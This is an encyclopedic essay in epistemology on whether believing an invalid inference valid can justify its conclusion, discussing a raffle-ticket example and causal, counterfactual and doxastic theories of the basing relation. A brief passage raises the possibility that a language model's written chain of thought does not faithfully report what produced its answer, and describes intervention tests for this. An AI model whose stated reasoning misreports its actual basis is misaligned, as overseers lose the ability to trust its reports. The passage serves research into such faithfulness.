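# Can believing that an inference is valid justify its conclusion when the inference is invalid?

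## Validity, support and justification

In epistemology, inferential justification is the justification that a belief gets from other beliefs. If someone sees that the streets are wet and concludes that it rained overnight, whether her conclusion is justified seems to depend on how well her belief about the streets supports it. But people often draw conclusions that do not follow from their premises. They usually believe that these conclusions do follow, and they may have good reason to, such as having learned the rule they used from a teacher or a reference book. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that a conclusion follows can justify it when the inference is invalid. The disagreement depends partly on what it takes for premises to support a conclusion, and partly on what it is to hold a belief for one reason rather than another.

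### The ticket example

Suppose a raffle has 1,200 tickets, numbered 1 to 1,200. Ana has one, which is equally likely to be any of the 1,200, and she has not looked at it. A reliable friend who has looked tells her that the square of the number on her ticket is divisible by 12. Ana infers that the number itself is divisible by 12.

Ana's conclusion does not follow from her premise. If she holds ticket 6, her premise is true, because 36 is divisible by 12, but her conclusion is false, because 6 is not. She relies on the rule that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 12, then so is the number. This rule closely resembles correct rules, which may be why it is easy to accept. It would hold with 6 or 10 in place of 12, but it fails for 12 because 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, with the factor 2 occurring twice. Squaring a number doubles the number of times each prime factor occurs, so a number with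 a single 2 and a single 3 among its prime factors has a square divisible by 12 without being divisible by 12 itself. The friend's report implies only that Ana's number is divisible by 6.

Ana makes an inference when she comes to believe the conclusion from the premise. The argument consists of the premise and the conclusion, which anyone could write down without believing either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* makes the same distinction. McHugh and Way's *Against the Taking Condition* (2016) treats inference as something that a person does, in contrast to a brute process by which some beliefs might cause another. A person can also see what an argument's premises entail without inferring its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments and Inferences* illustrates this with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's point that someone who notices that two of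 her beliefs entail a third claim may find that claim so implausible that she gives up one of the two beliefs instead.

An inference is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and invalid otherwise. Many logicians tie validity to form, the pattern that remains when one takes away everything except words like "all" and "not". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* explains that on this view even "my table is circular, therefore it is not square" is a doubtful case, because other arguments of the same pattern have true premises and false conclusions. A wider sense of validity suits the ticket example better, since whether an inference about divisibility is safe depends on arithmetic and not on the pattern of the sentences. Schechter uses this wider sense in *Epistemic Characterizations of Validity and Level-Bridging Principles*, and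 counts the inference from "Riley is a rooster" to "Riley is a male chicken" as valid. He also notes that some philosophers, including Harman's followers, think that only relations between propositions can be valid or invalid, never a piece of reasoning. They can take "Ana's inference is invalid" to mean that her conclusion does not follow from her premise, so the puzzle about her belief remains.

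An invalid inference can have a true conclusion. If Ana's ticket is number 24, its square is 576, or 48 × 12, and her premise and conclusion are both true. She has still reasoned badly, and McHugh and Way would say she reached the truth by luck.

The phrase "the number on the ticket" could pick out any of the 1,200 numbers, so the conclusion might be true or false. If a fixed number replaced the phrase, the conclusion would be necessarily true or necessarily false. It is necessarily true that 24 is divisible by 12, and an inference to a necessary truth is valid whatever the premise, because the conclusion cannot be false. *OSSA Day 3*, The Non Sequitur blog's notes on a talk by the philosopher David Hitchcock, lists this among the cases in which the preservation of truth becomes trivial. It is necessarily false that 6 is divisible by 12, and no report from a friend could make it likelier.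 It would therefore make little sense to ask how far the premise supports a conclusion about a fixed number, but we can ask this about the number on an unseen ticket and answer by counting.

### Support short of validity

Premises can support a conclusion without entailing it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 97% of the Republicans in a town voted for a certain candidate, and Jones is a Republican in that town. Jones therefore very probably voted for the candidate, though he may not have. Logicians call an argument like this inductively strong. Unlike validity, inductive strength comes in degrees.

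Ana's premise also gives her conclusion some support. Of the 1,200 tickets, 100 have numbers that are multiples of 12, so the probability of her conclusion is 1/12 before her friend speaks. Her friend's report rules out every ticket whose number is not a multiple of 6. That leaves 200 tickets, including the same 100 multiples of 12, so the probability rises to 1/2.

Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes the overall support for a hypothesis, which is its probability given all the evidence, from incremental support, which is the amount by which a piece of evidence raises that probability. The friend's report provides strong incremental support, since it makes the conclusion six times as probable as before, but the conclusion is then exactly as probable overall as its denial.

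That is too little for belief. A common way to connect probability with belief is the Lockean thesis, which Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* uses. According to this thesis, roughly, it is rational to believe something when it is rational to be confident enough of it. How much confidence is enough is debatable, but the threshold has to be above 1/2. Otherwise Ana could rationally believe that her number is divisible by 12 and also that it is not. Given only the report, she should be undecided.

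If Ana is nevertheless justified in believing outright that her number is divisible by 12, something other than the report must supply the rest of her justification. The obvious candidate is her linking belief, the belief that her premises support her conclusion. A linking belief can be as modest as thinking that the premises make the conclusion fairly likely, but Ana's is the strongest kind, because she thinks that her inference is valid.

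### Justification, truth and knowledge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes justification as the right standing of a person's beliefs with respect to knowledge, but notes that philosophers disagree about what that standing is. Some think it depends on how likely the belief is to be true, and others on whether the person formed it responsibly. A belief can meet the second standard without meeting the first. Ana, for example, may have been as careful as anyone could ask, but her conclusion still has only an even chance of being true, given what her friend told her.

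Most philosophers accept that a justified belief can be false. A physicist of the late 1700s who had studied Newton's arguments, and whose colleagues all accepted them, was plausibly justified in believing Newton's physics, although Einstein later showed that it was wrong. A belief can also be justified and true without being knowledge. If a clock has stopped at three o'clock and someone happens to read it at that time, their belief about the time is justified and true, but they don't know the time.

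The best-known argument for this last point is in Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier assumes first that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that if someone is justified in believing P, and P entails Q, and she deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then she is justified in believing Q. This second assumption doesn't apply to Ana, because it requires that P actually entail Q, and she only thinks that her premise entails her conclusion. The first looks more promising for her, since her belief in the rule might be a justified false belief. But philosophers dispute whether people can be justified in false beliefs about what follows from what, as they can be about physics.

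People can also lose a justification they had. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a justification one would otherwise have. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) opens with an example in which someone takes a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar", tastes the coffee, and finds that the bowl held salt. The label justified the belief that the bowl held sugar only until the first sip.

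Ana's case illustrates two of the kinds of defeater listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*. If a second friend looks at the ticket and tells her that it is number 18, she has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that her conclusion is false. If someone points out that 36 is divisible by 12 and 6 is not, she has an undercutting defeater, which removes whatever support she drew from the rule but does not show that her conclusion is false. The first friend's report is unaffected, and the probability of her conclusion is still 1/2.

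### Having a reason and believing for it

A person can have excellent reasons for a belief and hold it for a silly one. Epistemologists therefore distinguish two kinds of justification, a distinction that Roderick Firth introduced in 1978. Propositional justification is having good enough reason to believe something, whether or not one believes it or believes it for that reason. Doxastic justification is holding a belief in a justified way, which on the usual view requires holding it for the good reason one has. (Philosophers dispute which of the two explains the other, as Melis (2018), in *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes.)

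Turri illustrates the contrast with two jurors in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*. Miss Knowit and Miss Not have both followed a trial closely, and the evidence gives them good reason to believe that the defendant, Mr. Mansour, is guilty. Both come to believe it, Miss Knowit because of the evidence and Miss Not because Mansour looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification for believing that he is guilty, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified, and only she knows that he is guilty.

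The jurors differ in what their beliefs rest on. The basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses it to distinguish the good reasons that help to justify a person's belief from those she has but that don't help to justify it. Theories differ on whether a belief is based on a reason because the reason causes it, because the person judges the reason to be a good one, or because of some combination of the two.

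In *Varieties of Inference?*, Malmgren (2018) sets out what she calls the standard conception of inferential justification. On this conception, a belief is justified by inference only if there is a good argument for it, the person is already justified in believing the premises, and she bases her conclusion on them. Ana is justified in believing her premise, because her friend is reliable, and she may well base her conclusion on it. The problem is her argument, which is neither valid nor inductively strong. Malmgren says that there is no agreed, principled test of which forms of argument are good enough, but the usual examples are simple valid forms and some inductive ones. Anyone who thinks that Ana is justified all the same must hold either that her linking belief makes her argument good or that she did not need a good argument.

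### Three versions of the example

How plausible that is depends on where Ana's belief in the rule comes from, and on what it contributes to her conclusion.

In the seeming version, the rule seems obvious to her when she considers it, and she applies it to what her friend said. She has not worked it out or tested it on small numbers, and nobody has told her that it is correct.

In the textbook version, Ana has read the rule in a normally reliable mathematics textbook. The manuscript contained the correct rule, that a number whose square is divisible by 12 is divisible by 6, but the printer set 12 instead of 6. Ana has no way of suspecting this. She trusts the book as any sensible student would, and her evidence for the rule is the sort most people have for most of the mathematics they use.

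In the lucky-number version, Ana believes that the number on her ticket is divisible by 12 because 12 is her lucky number. She has heard her friend's report, but it played no part in convincing her. She cites the report and the rule only afterwards, when someone asks why she is so sure, and she may be sincere in doing so. *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, by Silva and Oliveira, describes a similar person, who has good reasons for a belief but holds it on a whim. Even if a belief in the rule could give Ana propositional justification for her conclusion, she would not hold the conclusion in a justified way, because she does not hold it for that reason.

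The lucky-number version also raises the question of whether the reasons someone states are the ones that produced the belief. Psychologists ask this about people, and researchers now ask it about language models too. A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it can use this ability to answer questions. A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that such a model writes before its answer.

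Stated reasoning is faithful when it correctly reports what produced the answer. In an intervention test, an experimenter looks for this by changing a stated step or the input and observing whether the answer changes. A friend could do much the same with Ana by showing her that the rule fails for 6. In the textbook version, she would presumably give up her conclusion, or at least become unsure of it. In the lucky-number version, she would still believe it and perhaps look for another rule to cite.

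## What makes a belief based on a reason

In the textbook version of the ticket example, Ana seems to believe that her number is divisible by 12 because of what her friend told her. In the lucky-number version, she cites the same report and the same rule, but she doesn't seem to believe her conclusion because of them. A theory of the basing relation should explain this difference. It also has to allow that a belief can be based on a bad reason, because people often believe things for reasons that don't support them.

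Most theories belong to one of four families. According to causal theories, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief in the right way. Counterfactual theories also allow reasons that would have caused the belief if things had been slightly different. According to doxastic theories, a person's belief is based on a reason if she thinks that the reason supports it. This second belief is called a linking belief. Causal-doxastic theories accept either a suitable cause or a suitable linking belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, adds two other kinds of account. In the first, basing depends on whether the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief if she loses the reason. In the second, it depends on what she would say to defend the belief.

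### Causal theories

Turri argues in *Believing For a Reason* that reasons make a difference to belief. Suppose you think a juror believes the defendant is guilty because of an eyewitness's testimony, but then learn that the testimony made no difference to whether she believes it or how strongly. You would conclude that the testimony was not her reason. Turri also thinks that something must explain why a belief rests on one available reason and not another. For example, a butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye may also see the reading on the scale. If he forms his belief about the weight for only one of these reasons, something must explain why it was that one. Causation would account for both points, since causes make a difference to their effects.

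A causal theorist still has to say what sort of cause a basis is. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the subject, rejects the idea that it is whatever originally caused the belief, because people can gain new bases for a belief and lose old ones. The more popular answer is that a basis sustains a belief, as a rope holds up a hanging plant. But most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, so whatever first persuaded them no longer sustains the belief. On this view, if they are still justified, they must have some present reason, such as knowing that they are usually right when they feel this sure.

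Paul Moser, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that a person's belief that P is based on her belief that Q when her believing Q and her associating P with Q sustain it "in a nondeviant manner". To associate them, she must at some time have been directly aware that Q supports P, and must as a result be disposed to think of Q when she attends to her evidence for P. She need not have put this awareness into words, just as someone can be aware of thirst before thinking "I'm thirsty". Moser intended the definition only for reasons that justify, so it does not settle what Ana's conclusion is based on. Ana also could not be aware that her premise entails her conclusion, because her inference is invalid.

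The causal account includes the word "nondeviant" because one belief can help to cause another without being the reason for it. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, he suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, and he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it is clearly not his reason for it. Causal theorists therefore need to say which causes a belief is based on, without just calling them nondeviant.

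Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. We test whether a reason is a direct cause of a belief by asking whether intervening on the reason could change the belief while the other relevant causes are held fixed. If we hold the scald fixed, changing the belief about Sylvia makes no difference to the belief about the leg, so the second belief is not based on the first. McCain also requires that the reasons actually cause the belief, and that together they be enough to cause it without any other direct cause.

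This makes long chains of reasoning hard to account for. If Sally infers q from p, and then infers t from q, her belief that t is not based on her belief that p, because the belief that p affects it only through her belief that q. McCain replies that her belief that t still depends on her belief that p. Direct causes can also be deviant. Turri describes Wilt, whose belief that the lettuce has wilted immediately causes, through a random brain malfunction, the belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. Turri uses the case against a similar proposal, on which a basis is the nearest mental cause of a belief, but it seems to be just as much of a problem for McCain's.

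Turri proposes that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason's causing the belief manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, which are habits of forming or sustaining beliefs, such as trusting one's eyes or reasoning in a certain pattern. Wilt has no habit of drawing conclusions about football from lettuce. Some links in the chain from Sylvia to the sore leg may manifest cognitive traits, but the chain as a whole does not.

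In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye replies to Turri with the example of Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class, and always believes he is running when he runs. Joe therefore has a settled habit of believing he is running when he believes he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing he is running. Turri could say that this habit isn't cognitive, because it works through the movement of Joe's legs. Ye answers that normal reasoning also works through purely physical events, in the brain. *Epistemic Reasons II* raises a different difficulty, which is that someone might recognize that a consideration has no bearing on one of her beliefs, and still have a flawed character that makes the consideration sustain it.

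Ye concludes that these solutions are mistaken about where the fault lies, because what matters is why the reason leads to the belief, not the path by which it does so. On Ye's theory, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief and does so because the person has the linking belief that the reason supports it. Ye distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone presses a mouse key and the cursor moves, the press is the triggering cause, and the engineers who built the computer are the structuring cause, because they are responsible for the press having that effect. Similarly, a reason triggers a belief, and the linking belief is part of what makes the reason able to do so.

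A reason and a linking belief can together cause a belief without the belief being based on that reason. Ye imagines someone who thinks that the room is hot, and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. The two thoughts excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he then believes that he is perspiring. Both thoughts helped to cause this belief, but the heat is not his reason for it.

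A case by Ram Neta, which Bondy and Carter discuss for another purpose in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, suggests that Ye's theory may be open to a similar objection. Roderick is dying, and his only consolation is that he once solved the Gettier problem, the problem of what knowledge requires besides justified true belief. A visitor proves to him that his solution fails. Roderick thinks that this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless. He falls into despair, and he comes to believe that conclusion out of despair, not by inference. If the failure makes him despair only because he thinks that it supports the conclusion, then his linking belief explains why believing that his solution fails led him to believe that his life was worthless. He then seems to meet Ye's condition, although he has not based his belief about his life on the failure.

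These difficulties do not affect the textbook version of the ticket example, where nothing strange happens between reason and conclusion. Ana would not believe that her number is divisible by 12 if she did not believe her friend, and she reasons in a habitual way. On McCain's, Turri's and Ye's theories, her friend's report is among the bases of her conclusion. The theories differ in how they treat her belief in the rule. The report would not have convinced her without that belief, so McCain's requirement that the reasons be sufficient on their own seems to make that belief part of the basis. Ye distinguishes bases from enablers, which are structuring causes, and Ana's belief in the rule is an enabler if it lets the report convince her.

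In the lucky-number version, the report has no effect on Ana, so causal theorists can deny that her conclusion is based on it. It is harder to say what her conclusion is based on instead. Her belief that 12 is her lucky number causes the conclusion, but on Ye's theory that belief is a basis only if she thinks it makes the conclusion likely. If she would deny this, her conclusion has a cause but no basis. Ye accepts a similar result about wishful thinking, that nobody can base a belief on a wish they regard as irrelevant to whether the belief is true.

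### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer argued in 1971 that a belief can be based on a reason that doesn't cause it. In his example, a lawyer's client appears to have committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in the cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows his client is innocent, and he recognizes that it does. But the murders were so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that one person committed all eight. The reasoning alone could not overcome this desire, so he stays convinced only because of his faith in the cards.

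Lehrer thought the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge. If he is right, and a reason can give someone knowledge only when her belief is based on it, then the lawyer's belief is based on reasoning that does not cause it.

Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing. When he clearly imagines that the lawyer believes solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows, or is justified in believing, that his client is innocent. In *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, Korcz (1997) examines Robert Audi's arguments for the same judgment. If the cards had come out differently, the lawyer would have had a false belief about his client. If the client had been guilty and the cards had come out the same way, the lawyer would still have believed him innocent.

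Korcz answers that these points depend on the cards being unreliable. If we suppose instead that they are perfectly reliable and that the lawyer knows it, the reasoning may add to his justification. But this weakens the example, because the cards then justify his belief by themselves, and the fact that he is justified no longer shows that his belief rests on the reasoning. The two sides dispute precisely whether the reasoning adds anything. Turri agrees with Goldman, but admits that he has found no plausible way to argue for this without begging the question.

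Like the lawyer, lucky-number Ana holds her belief entirely because of a superstition but would cite something else in its support, in her case her friend's report. Anyone who accepts that the lawyer's belief can be based on reasoning that did not produce it will have trouble denying that Ana's can be based on that report. The lawyer's reasoning is good and Ana's isn't, but that is a difference in the quality of their reasons, not in whether their beliefs are based on them.

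### Counterfactual theories

Marshall Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about what the lawyer's belief is based on, while still explaining basing in terms of causes. On his theory, a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it if the reason is a "pseudo-overdeterminant" of the belief. To test for this, we suppose that the belief's actual causes had not occurred, but that the person still had both the belief and the reason, and that her situation otherwise changed as little as possible. If the reason would then have caused the belief, the belief is based on it.

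Imagine the lawyer without the card reading, but with the same reasoning and the same belief that his client is innocent. We must also remove his desire to believe that the client is guilty, because without the cards it would have stopped him from believing in the client's innocence. Without that desire, nothing prevents the reasoning from convincing him, so on Swain's theory his belief is based on the reasoning. But Swain did not go as far as Lehrer, and Turri quotes Swain as seeing no ground for saying that the lawyer knows.

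Turri objects that a pseudo-overdeterminant need not make any difference. If a baseball team wins because one star pitches brilliantly, a second star who stayed in the clubhouse did nothing to win the game, even if he would have pitched and won if the first had not pitched.

Joseph Tolliver's objection is more damaging. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She knows that a pendulum of this length has this period, and vice versa. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. But suppose the measurement had not caused her belief about the length, and she had still held both beliefs. According to Tolliver, her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that she bases her belief about the length on her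 belief about the period.

The same thing happens to textbook Ana. We can suppose she knows that any number divisible by 12 has a square divisible by 12. If her friend's testimony had not caused her belief about the square, but she had held both beliefs anyway, her belief about the number could have caused her belief about the square. Swain's theory would therefore count her conclusion as a basis of her premise. A defender of the theory might reply that this new inference changes the person's situation too much to be allowed, but the theory would then need an account of which changes are allowed.

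Korcz argues that any such account will face further counterexamples, and gives the example of a doubtful lawyer who dismisses the reasoning about her client because of something in the card reading. Without the reading, she would not have this doubt, and the reasoning would convince her. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief is based on reasoning she actually rejects.

What the theory implies about lucky-number Ana depends on when she accepted the rule. If she already accepted it when she heard the report, the report would probably have convinced her even without her superstition, so her conclusion is based on the report. If she accepted the rule only when someone asked her why she was so sure, the report would not have convinced her before then.

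### Doxastic theories

Tolliver explained basing in terms of what the person thinks of her reasons. On his account, someone bases a belief on a reason when she meets three conditions. She has both the belief and the reason. She believes that the reason is evidence for the belief. And, roughly, if she had only just come to accept the reason, she would have become more confident that the belief is at least as likely to be true as she takes it to be. Tolliver included the last condition to handle the pendulum case. Because the student worked out the period from the length, he thought that learning the period would not make her more confident of the length. The lawyer plausibly meets all three conditions, so Tolliver can agree with Lehrer about him.

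Some who require a linking belief think it isn't enough. Audi, Helen Longino and Ye also require the reason to cause the belief. Lehrer's lawyer is a problem for all three, but Bondy and Carter defend the view that he bases his belief on the evidence. They think the complexity of Lehrer's story has distracted people, and they offer a simpler one. A lawyer works for a group of brain scientists. She has good evidence that her client is innocent, and through careful reasoning she recognizes that it is good. But the scientists have made such evidence unable to affect her beliefs about her client. She would let it affect them if she could.

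Bondy and Carter argue that this lawyer infers her client's innocence from the evidence, and that anyone who infers a conclusion from premises she believes has based the conclusion on them. To support the first claim, they define an inference as a mental act in which someone considers premises and a conclusion, and takes the premises to support the conclusion. They use Roderick's case to show that believing that one proposition supports another isn't enough. The person must believe that her own belief in the premise is a good reason for her own belief in the conclusion. They say that the lawyer made this connection and Roderick did not. They conclude that her belief is plausibly justified, but they do not claim that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card.

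Whether this is convincing depends on how Bondy and Carter define inference. If inferring something means coming to believe it from premises, the scientists' lawyer has not inferred that her client is innocent, because nothing in the evidence led her to believe it. She has only recognized that the evidence supports what she already believes. They challenge causal theorists to say why it should matter that a reason has no effect when the inference is otherwise normal. Causal theorists can reply that an inference is not normal if its premises have no effect on what someone believes.

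Other cases suggest that a linking belief isn't enough to make one belief based on another. Ezekiel belongs to a religious cult and believes everything its leader, Exidor, tells him. When Exidor says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for every other belief he has, Ezekiel accepts this. But it would be very strange if all his other beliefs were now based on his belief in God. Ezekiel seems to meet even Bondy and Carter's stricter condition, since he has accepted a claim about his own beliefs.

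Turri gives a less exotic example. Martin believes that Mars has a lot of water just below its surface, and that conditions for life are abundant throughout the universe. He judges each to be good evidence that there is life elsewhere. But months of failure on the academic job market have exhausted him so badly that his belief about Mars has no effect on his belief in life elsewhere, which he holds only because he thinks conditions for life are abundant. According to a doxastic theory, Martin can't judge both reasons to be good and believe for only one of them. Turri thinks he can, though it may be a little irrational.

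People also seem to base beliefs on reasons without having any linking belief. Young children apparently believe things for reasons before they have the concept of evidence. Bondy and Carter reply that children ask and answer "why" questions very early, and so know what it is to have a good or bad reason. They think children too young to do this may not be drawing inferences at all.

Adults can fail to notice their reasons too. In one of Korcz's examples, a bar feeds its customers subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels, and many come to believe it with no idea why. In another, Wiley has learned so much about roadrunners that when a blur crosses a desert road, he correctly concludes that it was one. If someone asks him how he knows, he appeals to the clear view he had of it. In fact he saw only the blur, and his belief is based on that and on what he had learned. If people can be this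 wrong about their reasons, a linking belief cannot be necessary for basing. (Jonathan Schaffer goes further and imagines a demon that makes people's beliefs rest on bad reasons without their noticing.)

A doxastic theory implies, as expected, that textbook Ana's conclusion is based on her friend's report, since she clearly thinks the report supports it. More surprisingly, it implies the same about lucky-number Ana if she is sincere when she cites the report and the rule, because she then has a linking belief. If she first formed that belief when someone questioned her, then on this theory her conclusion acquired a new basis at that moment, although nothing about why she holds it had changed.

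### Causal-doxastic theory

In his own theory, published in 2000, Korcz holds that a belief can be based on a reason in two ways. In the first, the reason causes or sustains the belief through a chain that consists only of beliefs, other reasons and inferences, and the person has not rejected the reason. This excludes the Sylvia example, because the chain there includes a dropped cup of tea. Korcz admits that it is hard to say exactly which events count as part of someone's thinking, so he does not claim to have fully solved the problem of deviant causes.

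The second route requires the person to believe, or be aware, that the reason is a good one for the belief, and to have no contrary opinion. The reason and the belief must also help to explain, in a similarly internal way, why she thinks the reason is good. The lawyer's belief can be based on the evidence by this route, because he examined the evidence and saw what it showed. Ezekiel's beliefs can't be based on his belief in God, because Exidor's word is his only ground for thinking that it supports them.

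Korcz uses an invalid inference to illustrate how someone can reject a reason. Someone believes that every great poet is a revolutionary and that Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary, and concludes that Neruda was a great poet. This does not follow, since there may be revolutionaries who are not great poets. Later he realizes that the inference is invalid, but by then he also believes that all winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature are great poets and that Neruda won it. He never stops believing that Neruda was a great poet, and he still believes both of his original premises. But his belief is no longer based on them, partly because he no longer thinks they support it.

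Before he noticed the mistake, his belief was based on those premises despite the invalid inference. Textbook Ana's conclusion is likewise based on her friend's report, because the report causes her to believe it. If someone then points out that the rule fails for 6, and she sees that the report does not support her conclusion, she rejects the report as a reason. Her conclusion would then no longer be based on the report, even if the report kept influencing her out of habit.

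In the lucky-number version, the report can become a basis by the second route. When someone asks Ana why she is so sure, she thinks about her conclusion and the report together and comes to believe that the report supports the conclusion. In his earlier discussion of the lawyer, Korcz set aside people who are merely rationalizing. But he thought the lawyer need not be rationalizing if he does not doubt the reasoning and is not dissatisfied with his original reasons. Ana could meet the same conditions, since she is happy with both the rule and her lucky number.

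Critics usually call the theory ad hoc, because basing is presumably one relation and the theory seems to join two unrelated ones to escape counterexamples. The reply is that basing a belief on a reason means taking proper account of what the reason supports, either by letting it influence what one believes or by reflecting on it. It would be odd if reflection never counted. This reply explains why a theory of justification should cover both. It is less clear that both produce the same relation, since a reason that becomes a basis purely by reflection may do nothing to explain why the person has the belief. Turri's exhausted Martin might also meet the conditions for basing a belief on a reason by reflection.

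Some later theorists look for a single condition instead. *Epistemic Reasons II* replaces the linking belief with treating something as a reason, which doesn't require the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat something as prey without the concept of prey. A belief is then based on a reason if the reason leads to it because the person treats considerations of that sort as reasons for beliefs of that sort. The survey explains this treating as a competence, in a thin sense that allows for reasoning by bad rules. *What the tortoise should do* (2024) describes a dilemma that theorists have faced. If they explain basing by a neutral process such as causation, they miss the fact that basing is something people do in response to what their beliefs are about. If they explain it by principles that link reasons to conclusions, they demand too much thought and risk an infinite regress.

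### Basing a belief on a bad reason

All four families of accounts imply that textbook Ana bases her conclusion on her friend's report. But basing her conclusion on the report doesn't make the report better evidence for it. The probability of her conclusion is still 1/2.

Bondy and Carter argue that a belief can be based on a reason that does not justify it. In one version of their example, Sam believes that it will rain today because a reliable forecast gave a 95% chance of rain. In the other, she believes it because her weekly horoscope said that she would see rain, and she hasn't seen any yet. In both versions, she bases her belief on a reason that she thinks is good, but only the forecast justifies the belief. Ye agrees that whether a belief is based on something should not depend on whether that thing is a good reason for it.

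Ye gives the linking belief some bearing on justification, since a belief is *properly* based on a reason only if the linking belief is justified. If textbook Ana is justified in believing the rule, there may be nothing wrong with how she gets from the report to her conclusion. But for Ye, a belief is doxastically justified only if the person also bases it on something that gives her propositional justification. Ana's belief could therefore be properly based and still lack a good enough reason.

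Her position would be better if the rule were one of her reasons. The rule and the report together entail that her number is divisible by 12, so she would have a valid argument with a false premise (an enthymeme, if she left the rule unstated). McCain's theory seems to allow the rule as a reason, because the report would not convince her without it. But if the rule is only an enabler, as Ye's distinction suggests, it explains why the report convinced her without being one of her premises.

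## Having justification and believing with justification

Textbook Ana bases her conclusion on her friend's report, but the report is too weak to justify it. Someone else might have strong enough reasons, base a belief on them, and still reason so badly that the belief seems unjustified. Cases like this are a problem for the most common account of how propositional and doxastic justification are related.

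### The usual account

On the usual account, a belief is doxastically justified if and only if the person has propositional justification for it and bases it on whatever provides that justification. Miss Not, the juror who believes that Mansour is guilty because he looks suspicious, meets the first condition but not the second.

The account treats propositional justification as more basic than doxastic justification. Demircioglu (2019), in *The priority of propositional justification*, finds some support for this in the fact that doxastic justification requires propositional justification, but not vice versa.

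Turri quotes versions of the account from Korcz, William Alston and several others, and argues that they all overlook how people use their reasons. A person can use good reasons badly, just as a carpenter can build a bad deck with the finest tools and lumber.

Turri's first example adds two jurors to the Mansour trial. Miss Proper and Miss Improper both know that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both conclude from these facts that he is guilty. But Miss Improper thinks the facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely only because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief doesn't seem justified, even though it is based on excellent evidence.

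A defender of the usual account could answer that Miss Improper has added a bad reason to her good ones, and that the account should cover only beliefs based on good reasons alone. Turri replies that the account would then cover very few beliefs, because we seldom believe something only for the reasons that justify it. He gives a second example in which nobody adds a bad reason.

### Ponens and Lacy

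Mr Ponens and Mr F. A. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, each man concludes that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". Lacy uses a rule that Turri calls modus profusus, which lets him infer any proposition from any two premises.

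Lacy's belief clearly isn't doxastically justified, because his rule would have let him conclude just as easily that the Spurs will lose. But the usual account implies that both men's beliefs are doxastically justified, since both men have propositional justification for the conclusion and base their belief on the premises that provide that justification.

Lacy's inference is valid by the definition used so far, because his premises can't be true while his conclusion is false. The rule he follows is invalid, though. There is a valid argument from his premises to his conclusion, but he didn't use it to reach that conclusion. The existence of a good argument can give someone propositional justification, but it doesn't guarantee that she has reasoned well.

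To keep the example from depending on any particular theory of basing, Turri stipulates that the premises cause each man's conclusion in a normal way, and that each man believes the premises are an impeccably good reason for it. Lacy therefore has a true linking belief, but it doesn't seem to make his conclusion justified. This doesn't settle Ana's case, since Lacy presumably has no good reason for his linking belief, whereas textbook Ana has one for hers.

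A change to the ticket example shows why this might matter. Suppose Ana's friend tells her that the square of her number is divisible by 144. Since 144 is 12 × 12, it follows that her number is divisible by 12. Ana doesn't notice this. Instead, she reasons that the square is also divisible by 12, and then applies her false rule. Like Lacy, she has a premise that entails her conclusion but uses a bad rule to reach it. If the rule only seemed obvious to her, her belief looks faulty in the same way as his. If she learned the rule from the misprinted textbook, it is much less clear that she has done anything wrong.

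Silva and Oliveira similarly observe that Miss Improper's belief no longer seems improper if we assume that she had enough evidence that tea leaves are trustworthy. Turri says that following modus profusus could never lead to a justified belief. He is surely right about that rule, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of every invalid rule.

### Replies on behalf of the usual account

Volpe (2017), in *Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, considers the suggestion that Ponens is justified partly by knowing that his conclusion follows validly from his premises. If that knowledge is one of the reasons that justify the conclusion, Lacy doesn't base his belief on all of them.

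This reply leads to a regress familiar from Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. If Ponens needs a third reason, that his two premises entail his conclusion, then he would seem to need a fourth, that those three entail it, and so on. Volpe also objects that the reply confuses reasons with requirements of rationality, a distinction he takes from John Broome. The fact that the Spurs will play the Pistons is a reason to believe that they will win, but the principle that people should believe what follows from their other beliefs is a requirement on how beliefs fit together, not another reason to expect a win.

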